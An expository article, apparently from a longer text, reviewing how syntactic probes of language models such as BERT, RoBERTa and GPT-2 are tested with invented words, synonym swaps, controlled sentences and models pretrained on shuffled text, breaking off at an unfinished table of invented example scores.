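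That rule does less well on longer sentences. On Hewitt and Manning's newspaper text it scored 48.9%, while a probe on the best layer of BERT-large scored 82.5%. A probe on ELMo's static embeddings scored only 26.8%, and adding a network layer with random weights, which mixes in the surrounding words, raised this to 59.8%. Hewitt and Manning concluded from the remaining gap that BERT's vectors contain whole syntax trees. (The structural probe is also one of the probes whose scores Agarwal and colleagues compared with models' behaviour.)

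These baselines show that BERT's score requires more than word order or static embeddings, but they don't show how much of the score depends on lexical cues in context. A probe could link *chopped* to *onion* just because people chop onions, and it would usually be right.

### Why reordering rarely helps

The argument swap is useful for testing role probes, but it leaves the undirected tree almost unchanged. In "The onion chopped the chef", the verb is still linked to both nouns, and each noun to its article. A probe that linked *chopped* to *chef* and *onion* because of their meanings would be right for both sentences. Linking neighbouring words would again score 75%. UUAS doesn't measure whether a probe identifies the subject, so it can't show whether the probe detects the swap.

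Scrambling a sentence disturbs its tree, but the scrambled sentence usually has no agreed tree to score a probe against, just as it has no agreed roles. Some reorderings preserve the tree, such as "The onion, the chef chopped", but English allows few of them.

Researchers can replace the words in a sentence and keep the order, which lets them keep the original tree, or they can write sentences in a construction whose tree they already know. A probe that detects grammar should still succeed in both cases.

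### Invented words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested tree probes on sentences full of invented words. They took the test portion of an English treebank of web text and replaced each word with a randomly chosen invented word of the same grammatical class, wherever they had one, so that a plural noun replaced a plural noun. One result begins "I povicated your briticists very much". They called these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and kept the original sentence's tree as the correct answer.

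They trained probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of the test set, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They used the structural probe and a "perceptron probe", which computes distances with the same formula but is trained to produce the right spanning tree, even if the distances themselves are wrong. They scored the perceptron probe with UUAS and the structural probe with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the probe ranks all word pairs correctly by distance.

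With the perceptron probe, the three models scored an average of 15.4 UUAS points lower on the invented words. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined static fastText embeddings with BERT's position vectors. FastText embeddings draw on the letter sequences inside a word, so they can reflect endings such as *-ed* even in invented words. BERT's remaining lead therefore probably comes from context, such as nearby function words.

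For the structural probe, comparison with two baselines that ignore words is more revealing. One links each word to its neighbour. The other builds a tree from the links between positions, such as the second and third words, that occur most often in training sentences of the same length. Each baseline therefore scores the same on real and invented words. BERT's correlation was 0.078 above that of the frequent-links baseline on real words, but only 0.037 above it on invented words. RoBERTa's lead over the same baseline shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580 on invented words, slightly below the neighbour baseline's 0.584.

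Hall Maudslay and Cotterell describe the first two changes as reductions of 53% and 77%. These percentages make the changes sound larger than they are, since the baseline's score is fixed and BERT's own correlation fell by only 0.041. The percentages are large because the leads were small to begin with. On ordinary text, a rule that never looks at the words already came close to BERT on this measure, which is arguably the more worrying result.

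Undirected trees without labels are easy to guess. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the treebank's 36 relation labels would raise the number to just over a billion. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore argued that even near-perfect scores on invented words would not show a deep understanding of syntax.

They also cautioned that the losses might reflect a weakness of the probes instead of the models. BERT's vectors might still contain the full tree of a nonsense sentence, in a form that the probe has not learned to use. A fairer test would train the probe on invented words as well, but they did not have enough such words.

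The way the study handled unfamiliar words may also have contributed. Language models split rare words into pieces, and the probe received only the vector of the first piece. For *povicated*, that might be the vector for *po*. In BERT and RoBERTa, this vector can still draw on the rest of the word. In GPT-2 it can't, because each vector draws only on the text up to that point, so the vector representing the verb would lack the ending *-ed*. This may partly explain why GPT-2 did worst, since invented words are much more likely than common ones to be split.

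Replacing words with invented ones removes cues from meaning but leaves cues from word endings and function words, such as *your*, which almost guarantees that a noun will follow. People use these same cues to parse Carroll's "Jabberwocky", so a probe that relies on them is using real evidence of grammar. But the probe could get many links right just by attaching *your* to the next plausible noun, without representing the rest of the tree.

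### Replacing a few words with synonyms

In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) made a less drastic substitution, replacing up to three words in a sentence with synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database. For example, "the food is good" became "the nutrient is good". They generated several candidates and used an automatic parser to favour those with nearly the same tree as the original. They then tested probes on BERT, RoBERTa and two sets of static embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec.

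With a limit of two replacements per sentence, UUAS fell by the following amounts, averaged over six treebanks:

| Vectors | Fall in UUAS (points) |
|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 11 |
| GloVe | 24 |
| BERT, three layers tested | 16 to 28 |
| RoBERTa, three layers tested | 18 to 21 |

UUAS fell by more than half with up to three replacements. La Malfa and colleagues concluded that syntactic representations in these models are brittle, and no less brittle in BERT than in static embeddings.

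That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. For each sentence, they recorded the replacement that hurt the probe most, so the losses estimate the worst case, not the typical effect. The lowest of several scores can be well below the original even when the average doesn't change. For example, if a probe's scores on ten versions of a sentence varied around 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest would be about 65% on average. The losses therefore can't be compared with the 15.4 points from the invented-word test, where each sentence had one random substitution.

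Some replacements also damage the grammar. In one sentence, "Environment Canada spokeswoman" became "surround Canada spokeswoman", and in another, "close to the Hudson River" became "finis to the Hudson River". The parser check reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. We can hardly expect a probe to find the original tree when a verb has replaced part of a name.

The comparison with static embeddings is more informative. Replacing one word leaves the GloVe vectors of all the others unchanged, so a GloVe probe that loses many links after two good substitutions must have depended on the exact words it saw. The probes in the main experiments had three layers and around ten million parameters, more than enough to memorise such details. BERT's similar losses may therefore reflect these large probes more than BERT itself.

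The design is a rather weak control for lexical cues. It replaces a few words with others meant to have the same word class and roughly the same meaning, and it leaves the rest unchanged. A probe that linked verbs to their likely objects by meaning could still pass, since *chopped* goes with *shallot* about as well as with *onion*.

### Distance, depth and intervening nouns

Instead of replacing words in natural text, one can build sentences in which the words give no hint about the links. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, generated 80,000 sentences from a small shared vocabulary, with constructions such as these:

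- **Prepositional phrases:** "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- **Center embedding:** "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- **Right branching:** "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

The nouns all name people or animals, any of which could move, so the association between mice and moving doesn't help a probe link *moves* to *mouse* rather than *cat* or *fox*. The probe could still use other cues, such as word position, function words and number agreement between nouns and verbs.

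Diego-Simón and colleagues trained two probes, the structural probe and the Polar Probe, on ordinary web text, using layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. The Polar Probe also uses the angle between two mapped words to predict the direction and type of their link. The researchers then checked whether the resulting trees linked each subject to its verb.

The distance between the subject and verb had the largest effect. Some test sentences had adverbs between the two, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", which changed the distance without adding another noun. A distance of three words reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The Polar Probe's accuracy declined more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because learning the type of link makes it rely less on distance.

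Depth also affected how well the probes did. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root of the tree. In center-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are always next to each other, as with *fox* and *protects* above, but the probes found this link less often when the sentence had more levels. In natural text, when the head of a link was ten levels deep, the trained probes did about as well as measuring distances between the model's raw vectors.

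In a center-embedded sentence, the more deeply embedded a subject is, the closer it is to its verb. The probes did best on the deepest subject-verb pairs, which suggests that distance affects their accuracy more than depth does.

The Polar Probe also made mistakes on sentences in which a single prepositional phrase added a second noun, like "The keys to the cabinet are big". It often linked the verb to both nouns, and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. This is partly another effect of distance, since the second noun is next to the verb, but distance can't explain why the probe made more mistakes when both nouns were singular or both were plural. In "The mouse by the cats moves", the verb form rules out *cats* as the subject, but in "The mouse by the cat moves" it fits either noun. The probe also made more mistakes when the verb didn't agree with its subject. It was evidently sensitive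 to agreement, though often not enough to find the right subject.

An early demonstration had looked more encouraging. In Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, published alongside the original probe, a structural probe on BERT-large kept a subject and its verb close together as more nouns came between them, even when the verb had the wrong number. The demonstration used four sentences and was offered as a suggestion for future work. The later results don't necessarily contradict it, since Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that BERT-large handled intervening nouns somewhat better than the other models. BERT can use the whole sentence when it computes the subject's vector, while Mistral and Llama compute that vector before they reach the verb.

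Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested whether the predictability of words affected probe accuracy. They measured predictability by surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives a word after the words before it. In natural text, surprisal had little or no effect on accuracy. In the controlled sentences, its effects were small and inconsistent. Accuracy rose slightly when the head was surprising and fell when the dependent was. They suggested that probes should therefore generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to long or deeply nested ones.

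This result is compatible with the losses on invented words, because surprisal differs from lexical cues. In "The lawyer saved the onion", *onion* is surprising, but its vector still indicates that it is a noun and a likely object. Replacing it with an invented word removes that information. A probe could therefore rely heavily on the meanings of words and still be unaffected by how predictable they are.

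The effects of distance may come from the probe's training data, in which links between adjacent words are by far the most common. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest this explanation, but also consider that models may encode trees in a way no linear map can recover, or may not encode them accurately at all. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right. The probes did much better than a baseline that used only linear distance, so something besides proximity contributes to their scores.

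### Accuracy for each grammatical relation

UUAS combines easy and hard links in one number. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (August 2026) calculated the score separately for each of 42 relations, such as subject, object and adverbial clause, in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. They used newspaper text to train structural probes on five models, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. BERT-base had the highest overall UUAS, 81.5%, three points above GPT-J.

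Accuracy varied widely between relations. In BERT-base, the probe did best on fixed expressions such as "as well as" and on the auxiliary in a passive, as in "was saved". It did worst on links between clauses, such as the adverbial clause link between *burned* and *forgot* in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". It did better on objects than on subjects. Frequency did not explain these differences. For example, passive auxiliaries and adverbial clauses are about equally common in the study's comparison data, with 286 and 293 links.

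Like non-prototypical nouns, the hard relations are so rare that errors on them have little effect on the overall score. Five relations that mostly connect nearby words make up about half of the 33,686 links: articles, adjectives, noun compounds, prepositions and the objects of prepositions. Adverbial clauses make up less than 1%, so a probe that missed all of them would lose only 0.9 points of UUAS.

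Vigneaux and colleagues then looked for properties of a relation that predict the probe's accuracy on it. These were the mean of the log distance between the linked words, the standard deviation of that log distance, and the diversity of the relation's heads. For example, the head of an "article" relation is always a noun, while a coordinating *and* can attach to nouns, verbs, adjectives and more.

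They measured diversity with a version of entropy that takes similarity between words into account:

*H* = −Σ_*x* *p*(*x*) log₂ Σ_*y* *Z*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*y*).

Here *p*(*x*) is how often word *x* is the head, and *Z*(*x*, *y*) is the cosine similarity between the static embeddings of two words, with negative values set to zero. Suppose a relation has two equally common heads. If their similarity is 0, *H* is 1 bit, as with ordinary entropy. If their similarity is 0.5, each inner sum is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so *H* falls to about 0.42 bits. If their similarity is 1, *H* is 0, because the relation effectively has one head.

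For BERT-base, the best-fitting equation was

accuracy = 1.045 − 0.082*H* − 0.252*m* + 0.163*s*,

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the log distance. The equation accounts for 74% of the variation between relations, with common relations counting more. One extra bit of head diversity lowers the predicted accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Doubling every distance adds log 2 to *m* and leaves *s* unchanged, so with natural logarithms it lowers the prediction by about 17 points. The positive effect of *s* seems odd at first, but for a given mean, a wider spread tends to come with more short links.

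All three effects had the same direction in every model, and the equation explained between 61% and 75% of the variation. The pattern disappeared in a model pretrained on shuffled sentences. Measuring similarity with BERT's own contextual vectors instead of static embeddings hardly changed the result. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

The effect of head diversity suggests that probes do not recover relations independently of the words involved. If a probe detected "subject of" as an abstract relation, it shouldn't matter whether the verbs were alike. Vigneaux and colleagues similarly argued that the models themselves have difficulty abstracting away from particular words.

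But head diversity also reflects grammatical variety. A relation whose heads include nouns, verbs and adjectives combines several constructions, and one linear map may not fit them all, even if the model represents each one well. Comparing relations whose heads all share a word class would help separate the two explanations. The analysis is also purely correlational. It can show where probes do poorly on ordinary text, in which every lexical cue is still present, but not how they would do if those cues were removed.

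### Sentences with the same tree distance

All these studies ask whether a probe recovers the treebank's links. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, a study from May 2026, instead held the tree distance between two words constant and checked whether the probe's estimate changed anyway. Its 1,000 sets of questions each have three versions:

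| Version | Example | Words from subject to verb | Change in probe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 1 | (reference) |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | 0.08 to 0.31 longer |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 1 | 0.10 to 0.29 shorter |

The last column gives the range of median changes in estimated distance across 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The distance is between the embedded subject, *him* or *he*, and the embedded verb, *eat* or *ate*. According to Chen and Chin, these words are one link apart in all three versions. Yet in every model, at most layers, the estimate was longer than the reference in the infinitival version and shorter in the finite one.

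The extra word *to* could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one. Chen and Chin propose an explanation from the Minimalist Program, Noam Chomsky's framework for syntax, which divides a sentence into units called phases. A finite clause like "he ate" forms a phase that contains both subject and verb, while the other two versions have no such phase. If models represent words in the same phase as more closely related, the probe should place them closer together.

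The three versions share *what*, the embedded subject and the embedded verb, so a probe can't tell them apart by the topic of the question or by who eats what. Some lexical cues still differ, because the main verb changes, the pronoun can be *him* or *he*, and the embedded verb can be *eat* or *ate*.

To control for the main verb, Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect him to eat?" with "What did she expect he ate?" The distance was again longer in the infinitival version in all 13 models, but this could be the effect of *to*. The more surprising finding, that the words are closer together with finite clauses than with bare ones, was less consistent. With *expect* as the main verb, the median change in distance for finite clauses was slightly positive in four of the models.

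The form of the embedded verb is a less likely explanation. One of the 20 embedded verbs is *read*, which is spelled the same in the present and past, so "What did she see the student read?" and "What did she think the student read?" differ only in the main verb. Chen and Chin found the shorter distance in finite clauses for all 20 verbs in 11 of the 13 models, so in those models it also appeared with *read*. However, the average for *read* includes sentences with pronoun subjects. Reporting results for *read* with only subjects like *the student*, which don't change form, would give a cleaner comparison.

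The treebank's annotation could also explain part of the result. Universal Dependencies, the scheme used in the probes' training data, normally treats *him* in "expect him to eat" as the object of *expect*, which puts it two links from *eat*. The same may apply to "see him eat". The probe would then have learned that finite subjects are closer to their verbs. Chen and Chin checked their distances with an automatic parser that attaches *him* to *eat*, and acknowledged that the other analysis would make the distance longer. But if annotation explained the whole result, *what* should be closer to the subject in finite sentences than in bare ones, and all 13 models showed the opposite.

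While a model processed one question, Chen and Chin also replaced its internal vector for the main verb with the vector from a matching question of another type, for instance using the vector for *think* in place of the one for *expect*. The words of the question stayed the same, so neither *to* nor the form of the pronoun could cause a change. In 8 of the 13 models, the distances from *what* to the subject and from the subject to the verb both shifted in the predicted directions, whichever question type supplied the vector. Exchanging the vectors of two main verbs of the same type had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

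This is good evidence that the main verb influences how these models represent the clause after it. It is weaker evidence for phases specifically, because the vector for *think* carries whatever the model has learned about that verb, including that it rarely takes a person as its direct object. The intervention holds the words in the embedded clause constant but changes this lexical cue.

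## Checking a probe against models pretrained on shuffled text

The tests so far change the sentences and keep the language model the same. Researchers can instead change the model, by pretraining one only on sentences with their words in random order. They then train a probe on this shuffled model's vectors, using ordinary sentences and the usual treebank labels. English marks much of its grammar by word order, so the shuffled model had little opportunity to learn that grammar. If the probe scores nearly as well on the shuffled model as on a normal one, its score on the normal model can't depend much on grammar that model learned.

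The probe's score may come from word associations, since shuffled sentences still show which words tend to occur together. The model may have learned, for example, that *chef*, *chopped* and *onion* are related. The probe may also have learned some grammar itself, because it trains on thousands of sentences in normal order, along with their trees. Or the shuffling may have left traces of the original order, from which the model could have learned some grammar.

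The normal order of the probe's sentences also matters because the shuffled model still receives each word's position. Its vector for *onion* can record that *onion* is the fifth word, and a probe can use that information even if the model learned nothing about where objects appear in English sentences.

### Four kinds of pretraining text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained several copies of RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers and 125 million parameters. They started from 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles and changed the text as follows:

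| Model | Pretraining text | What the text preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordinary sentences | Everything |
| Block-shuffled | Sentences in random order, with blocks of two, three or four words kept whole | Word order inside each block |
| Fully shuffled | Sentences in a random order in which no word keeps its place | Which words share a sentence |
| Frequency-only | Words drawn at random from the whole corpus, with names kept whole | How common each word is |

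They pretrained each model three times from different random starting points.

Sinha and colleagues shuffled every sentence with the same random seed, which could give all sentences of the same length the same new order. This is a slight concern because models can partly learn to undo a fixed shuffle. To check, the researchers pretrained another model with varied seeds and fine-tuned both models on language-understanding tasks. Most scores hardly changed, so they concluded that the original model had not reconstructed the normal order. They did not run this check on the probes.

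### Scores for whole dependency trees

Sinha and colleagues took their main probe from *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), which argues that researchers should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. A complex probe may learn the task by itself, while a very simple one can use little more than the identity of each word. When Pimentel and colleagues favoured the simplest probes, vectors that only identified the word nearly always looked better than BERT's. They recommended the harder task of predicting whole dependency trees, because BERT did far better than static embeddings on it.

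On this recommended task, the shuffled models did surprisingly well. The table gives UAS, the percentage of words for which the probe finds the correct head, on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank:

| Probe | Normal | Fully shuffled | Frequency-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 66.47 | 57.20 | 57.28 |
| Multilayer | 86.99 | 79.43 | 80.07 |
| Full parser | 95.42 | 95.90 | 95.81 |

The frequency-only model is the most informative comparison. It was never trained on real sentences, so it can't have learned which words tend to occur together or how English orders them. Yet the multilayer probe scored 80% on it, slightly more than on the fully shuffled model. The probe scored 87% on the normal model, so by this comparison, pretraining on real text added only about 7 points. The probe could presumably get the other 80 from the identity and position of the words, together with what it learned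 from 39,832 training sentences.

Word co-occurrence therefore also contributed little here, since the fully shuffled model had access to it and the frequency-only model did not. Co-occurrence seems to matter more when the probe is given two linked words and has to name the relation between them. On the same treebank, a linear probe for this task scored 88.35% with the normal model, 82.34% with the fully shuffled one and 78.59% with the frequency-only one. On a smaller treebank of web text, the fully shuffled model had no such advantage over the frequency-only one, but its scores there varied by about 3 points between pretraining runs.

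Keeping short blocks of words intact closed most of the remaining gap for whole trees. With blocks of two words, the multilayer probe reached 84.72%. With blocks of four, the linear probe scored 66.49%, the same as on the normal model. A model can therefore match a normally pretrained one on this test without being trained on long sentences in their original order.

The normal model's advantage disappears with the full parser in the last row, which is a much more powerful network. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the parser did most of the learning itself. The parser has several recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word, and it compresses the language model's vectors to 100 numbers before using them. A researcher who saw only the normal model's 95% might conclude that RoBERTa encodes syntax very well.

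Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use random labels, so they would miss a probe that learned a rule such as "an article attaches to the next noun". A model pretrained on shuffled text can reveal such a probe, because researchers keep the real labels when they probe that model.

### Scores for whole sentences

Sinha and colleagues also trained probes on a single vector for each sentence, taken from the last layer. Here the results depended heavily on the task:

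| What the probe predicts | Normal | Fully shuffled | Frequency-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 85.05 | 83.49 | 71.25 |
| Whether the object is singular or plural | 75.94 | 83.44 | 66.63 |
| The depth of the sentence's tree | 35.97 | 40.24 | 32.53 |
| Which word from a list the sentence contains | 31.83 | 64.03 | 36.60 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have traded places | 81.82 | 58.37 | 57.42 |
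| Whether two joined clauses have traded places | 70.87 | 56.98 | 56.26 |

A probe can predict the number of a sentence's subject without identifying the subject. In "The chefs chop the onions", both nouns and the verb are plural, so any of them gives the right answer. The model pretrained on fully shuffled text nearly tied with the normal one on this task, which suggests that such cues are usually enough. It was also twice as easy to tell from the shuffled model's vectors which words a sentence contained, which may be why it did better than the normal model on object number.

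The swapped-neighbours task removes that shortcut, because exchanging two words leaves the list of words unchanged. The fully shuffled model fell to 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But the task still does not isolate syntax, because the block-shuffled models scored 75% to 77%, and they had learned mainly which words commonly appear next to each other.

The word-list result also shows why the difference in probe scores between a normal and a shuffled model doesn't measure grammar alone. Pretraining on shuffled text also changes what other information a probe can easily read from the vectors. The normal model may have scored lower than the shuffled one on tree depth for that reason, rather than because shuffled text teaches a model anything about trees.

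### Tests without a trained probe

A trained probe can learn part of the task, so Sinha and colleagues also tested the models' own predictions. They hid a word, usually a verb, and checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than an incorrect one. For "The keys to the cabinet ___ big", *are* should get a higher probability than *is*.

On Wikipedia sentences with at least one other noun between the subject and the verb, the normal model chose correctly 91.17% of the time and the model pretrained on fully shuffled text 58.96%. The model pretrained on text shuffled in blocks of four scored only 66.93%, although it had tied with the normal model on the linear tree probe.

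On a set of constructed sentence pairs, the normal model scored 88.05%, the fully shuffled one 70.69% and the frequency-only one 50.10%. On a third set, in which random words replaced the originals, the normal and shuffled models scored almost the same, at 68.66% and 68.10%. These two averages are unreliable because the standard deviation between pretraining runs was 12 points for the normal model and 14 for the shuffled one.

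Accuracy probably overstates how well the shuffled models perform. In the Wikipedia sentences with one intervening noun, the normal model gave the correct form 25 percentage points more probability than the incorrect one on average, compared with 0.08 points for the fully shuffled model. The fully shuffled model often gave both forms almost no probability, so a tiny difference between them determined whether its answer counted as correct.

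These tests are also harder for a shuffled model because it has to predict words in sentences unlike any it trained on, so some of its losses may reflect unfamiliar input. Unlike a probe, the tests also require the model to use what it has learned. Still, the gaps are so much larger than those from the tree probes that it would be hard to argue that the models have nearly the same command of syntax.

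### Order that survives the shuffling

A high score on a shuffled model is evidence against a probe only if the shuffling removed all information about word order. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) argued that it had not, and identified three ways this information survives.

The most important one involves the pieces into which RoBERTa splits rare words. *Jabberwocky*, for instance, might become *Jab*, *ber*, *wock* and *y*. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them, so each word's pieces stayed together in order. A model can learn from these pieces that the token after *wock* is often *y*, and so that neighbouring positions are related.

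Short sentences also tend to keep some of their original adjacent word pairs when shuffled, and the rule that no word may keep its place makes this worse. Under that rule, a three-word sentence has only two possible new orders, and each keeps one of the two original pairs. For example, "Chefs chop onions" becomes either "chop onions Chefs" or "onions Chefs chop". A two-word sentence is always reversed.

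Sinha and colleagues measured such overlap in a million sentences with BLEU-2, a score based on matching words and pairs of adjacent words. The full shuffle scored 0.49, where 1 would mean no change. Since all the single words match, about a quarter of the pairs must have remained by the usual formula. A random shuffle of 15 words should keep only about one pair in 15, so short sentences or a variant of the formula may have raised the score.

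The least obvious leak is sentence length. Short and long sentences tend to use somewhat different words, and only long sentences have a thirtieth word. A position therefore gives some information about which words are likely to appear there, even after shuffling.

To test these explanations, Ravishankar and colleagues trained very small versions of RoBERTa on 100,000 sentences and compared the vectors the models learned for each position. Shuffling whole words produced a regular pattern of similarity between nearby positions. Shuffling word pieces weakened the pattern but did not remove it. The pattern vanished when they shuffled tokens across the whole corpus, which broke the link between words and sentence length. When they then drew random words mostly from one half of the vocabulary for short sentences and from the other half for long ones, a pattern returned.

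These experiments show that shuffled text can teach a model something about positions, but it is less clear whether the model learns much English grammar from it. Learning that *wock* precedes *y* doesn't teach a model that subjects precede verbs, although the surviving word pairs could help a little.

### Probing for word order itself

Ravishankar and colleagues also probed the full-sized models for word order directly. They took last-layer vectors for words in ordinary sentences and trained a logistic regression to predict which of two words came first. A separate linear regression predicted each word's position. They scored it by *R*², the share of the variation in position it explains, and tested it only on words missing from its training data.

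| Model | Which word comes first? | Position (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80.40% | 0.68 |
| Fully shuffled | 71.82% | 0.60 |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 50.22% | 0.03 |

The accuracies are for 10,000 training examples. The last model comes from Sinha and colleagues, who removed RoBERTa's only source of information about word order.

Ravishankar and colleagues concluded that models pretrained on shuffled text contain substantial information about the original word order. That is true of the test sentences, but the models received those sentences in their original order, with a position vector for each word. The result shows that this information is still readable after 12 layers, not that the models learned which orders are normal in English. An untrained network with position vectors would be a useful comparison, because it might preserve the positions just as well.

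A tree probe's score on a model pretrained on shuffled text matters whether it is high or low. The probe can combine a word's identity with its position and learn from the treebank how the two relate to the parse tree.

Ravishankar and colleagues then examined which links a probe recovers. They used a bilinear probe on the vectors themselves instead of the probe from the 2021 study, whose extra layers made it work more like a parser. They expected shuffled models to do well on links between neighbouring words and worse on longer ones. Relative to the normal model, the fully shuffled model did best on adjacent words, but its results for longer links were less regular. For the model without position vectors, the gap grew almost steadily with distance. Because many dependency links are short, a shuffled model can get a respectable overall score even if it connects distant words poorly.

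The gap between models also widens when a test's designers remove lexical cues. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on fully shuffled text scored on average 3.3 points below the normal one on the tasks that Sinha and colleagues had used. It scored 7 and 12 points below the normal one on two tasks that Ravishankar and colleagues added, whose designers had filtered out examples that superficial cues could solve.

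### A structural probe that scores no better than chance

In 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues tried a structural probe on the same fully shuffled model and got a very different result. UUAS, which ignores the direction of links, stayed between 0.084 and 0.093 from the input vectors to the last layer, whereas BERT-base peaked at 0.815. They concluded that the shuffled model doesn't encode dependency trees in any layer.

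A score of 0.093 is about what random trees would score. A sentence of *n* words has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, and a tree links *n* − 1 of them, so a random tree contains any given link with probability 2/*n*. The training part of this treebank has 800,466 scored links in 39,832 sentences, or about 20 per sentence. A tree with 20 links has 21 words, which makes 2/*n* about 0.095.

Vigneaux and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy hardly depended on the distance between words for the shuffled model, unlike for BERT. A random tree would produce the same result, because it finds near and distant links equally often. They also noted that fixed expressions such as "as well as" were among the easiest relations for BERT but among the hardest for the shuffled model. But the data contained only 51 such links, and at a success rate of 9% the probe would find about five, give or take two,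 so the new ranking of rare relations could easily be noise.

The experiment shows that the patterns found in BERT do not come from the scoring method or the treebank alone. It provides less evidence about what a model can learn from co-occurrence, because a probe that performs at chance has not been shown to extract any information from the vectors.

### Why the 2021 and 2026 scores differ

The 2021 linear probe scored 57% on a model where the structural probe scored 9%. No experiment has changed one feature of the set-up at a time, so the explanations below are inferences from how the probes work.

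The difference in metric can't explain the gap. UAS is stricter than UUAS because the probe must also get the direction of each link right. Picking a head at random in a 21-word sentence would succeed only about 5% of the time. Scoring the 2021 probes by UUAS should therefore have raised their results and widened the gap.

The probe's capacity explains part of the difference. The multilayer probe could have up to five layers and 1,024 hidden units, while the structural probe is a single matrix with about 49,000 parameters. Hewitt and Manning designed the structural probe so that it could not simply learn to parse. To check this, they represented each word as a blend of static embeddings, weighted towards its neighbours. The probe scored 51.7%, barely above the 48.9% from linking every word to the next. But extra layers can't explain why even the linear probe did so much better in 2021.

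The form of the probe probably matters more. The 2021 probes build on a parser that scores every possible head for a word. Even if the vectors recorded only each word's class and position, such a probe could give one point if the classes fit, as when an article attaches to a noun or a noun to a verb, and another if the head is the next word. In "The chef chopped the onion", *The* then gets 2 points with *chef* and 1 with *onion*, while the second *the* gets 2 with *onion* and 1 with *chef*. Both nouns score highest with *chopped*, so the probe finds all four links without any syntax in the vectors.

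A structural probe can't score links this way, because it has to represent every link as a short distance between vectors. If the vectors depended only on the word, all copies of *the* would lie at the same point. The spanning tree would link them to each other first, wasting four links in a sentence with five copies. The probe can therefore make much less use of word identity, even when the vectors record it perfectly.

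The training objective adds to the difficulty. The 2021 probes learned to choose the right head, whereas the structural probe learns to match the tree distance between every pair of words, most of which are not linked. When the vectors carry little information about these distances, the probe can limit its error by placing nearly all pairs at a typical distance. Tiny differences then decide which links enter the spanning tree, and the result looks random. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a parser that had the same simple parameters but a different objective, and the parser scored higher on UUAS. That comparison used a normally trained multilingual BERT, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a shuffled model.

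Hewitt and Manning expected any model that encodes word positions to match the neighbour baseline, and Ravishankar and colleagues could predict positions from the shuffled model with an *R*² of 0.60. But positions in 20-word sentences have a standard deviation of about 5.8, so an *R*² of 0.60 would leave a typical error of 5.8 × √0.4, or 3.7 places, which is far too imprecise to identify the next word. The structural probe can use 64 dimensions and might do better, but it is not guaranteed to find the neighbours.

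Even with these handicaps, 0.093 seems too low. A structural probe on ELMo's static embeddings, which contain no positions, scored 26.8%. The shuffled model's input vectors contain both the words and their positions, yet the probe did no better than chance on them. A technical fault may explain this, such as a mismatch between the model and its tokenizer or a probe that failed to train, so it is too early to treat the score as a measure of how much syntax the model encodes.

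Two further runs would help settle the question. The first would apply the same structural probe to the normal RoBERTa from the 2021 study, because it shares the shuffled model's architecture and source text, while BERT-base differs from the shuffled model in more than word order. The second would apply the probe to an untrained control like the one in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020), which keeps the trained word and position vectors but gives the layers above them random weights. If the probe scored well above chance on that control but still failed on the shuffled model, the likely cause would be a problem with the shuffled model or its processing.

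Researchers can also probe a second model, pretrained on text from which it could learn word order but not which words belong together. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) uses both kinds of text to study how models learn verb meanings from speech addressed to children. One version of the speech shuffles the words. The other keeps the sentence structure but replaces words that usually accompany a verb, as in "you can eat your one when it's built". Probing models pretrained on each version would show how much word order and word associations each contribute to the score.

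## Training the probe on reordered sentences as well

A probe trained on ordinary sentences can fail on reordered ones either because the representations don't contain the property, or because they do but the probe learned a lexical cue instead. Researchers can often tell which by training a second probe on reordered sentences, then testing both probes on both kinds of sentence.

### What the four scores can mean

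The second probe helps only if the words in its training set don't predict the labels. We can arrange this by making two reordered versions of each clause. From "The chef chopped the onion" we get:

- "The onion chopped the chef", in which the onion is the subject
- "The onion, the chef chopped", in which the chef is the subject

Each noun is the subject once and the object once, and the onion comes first both times. A probe that relies on the words, the order of the nouns, or both therefore scores 50% on the reordered sentences.

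The percentages below are invented. "Natural → reordered" means that the probe was trained on natural sentences and tested on reordered ones.

| Invented case | Natural → natural | Natural → reordered | Reordered → natural | Reordered → reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
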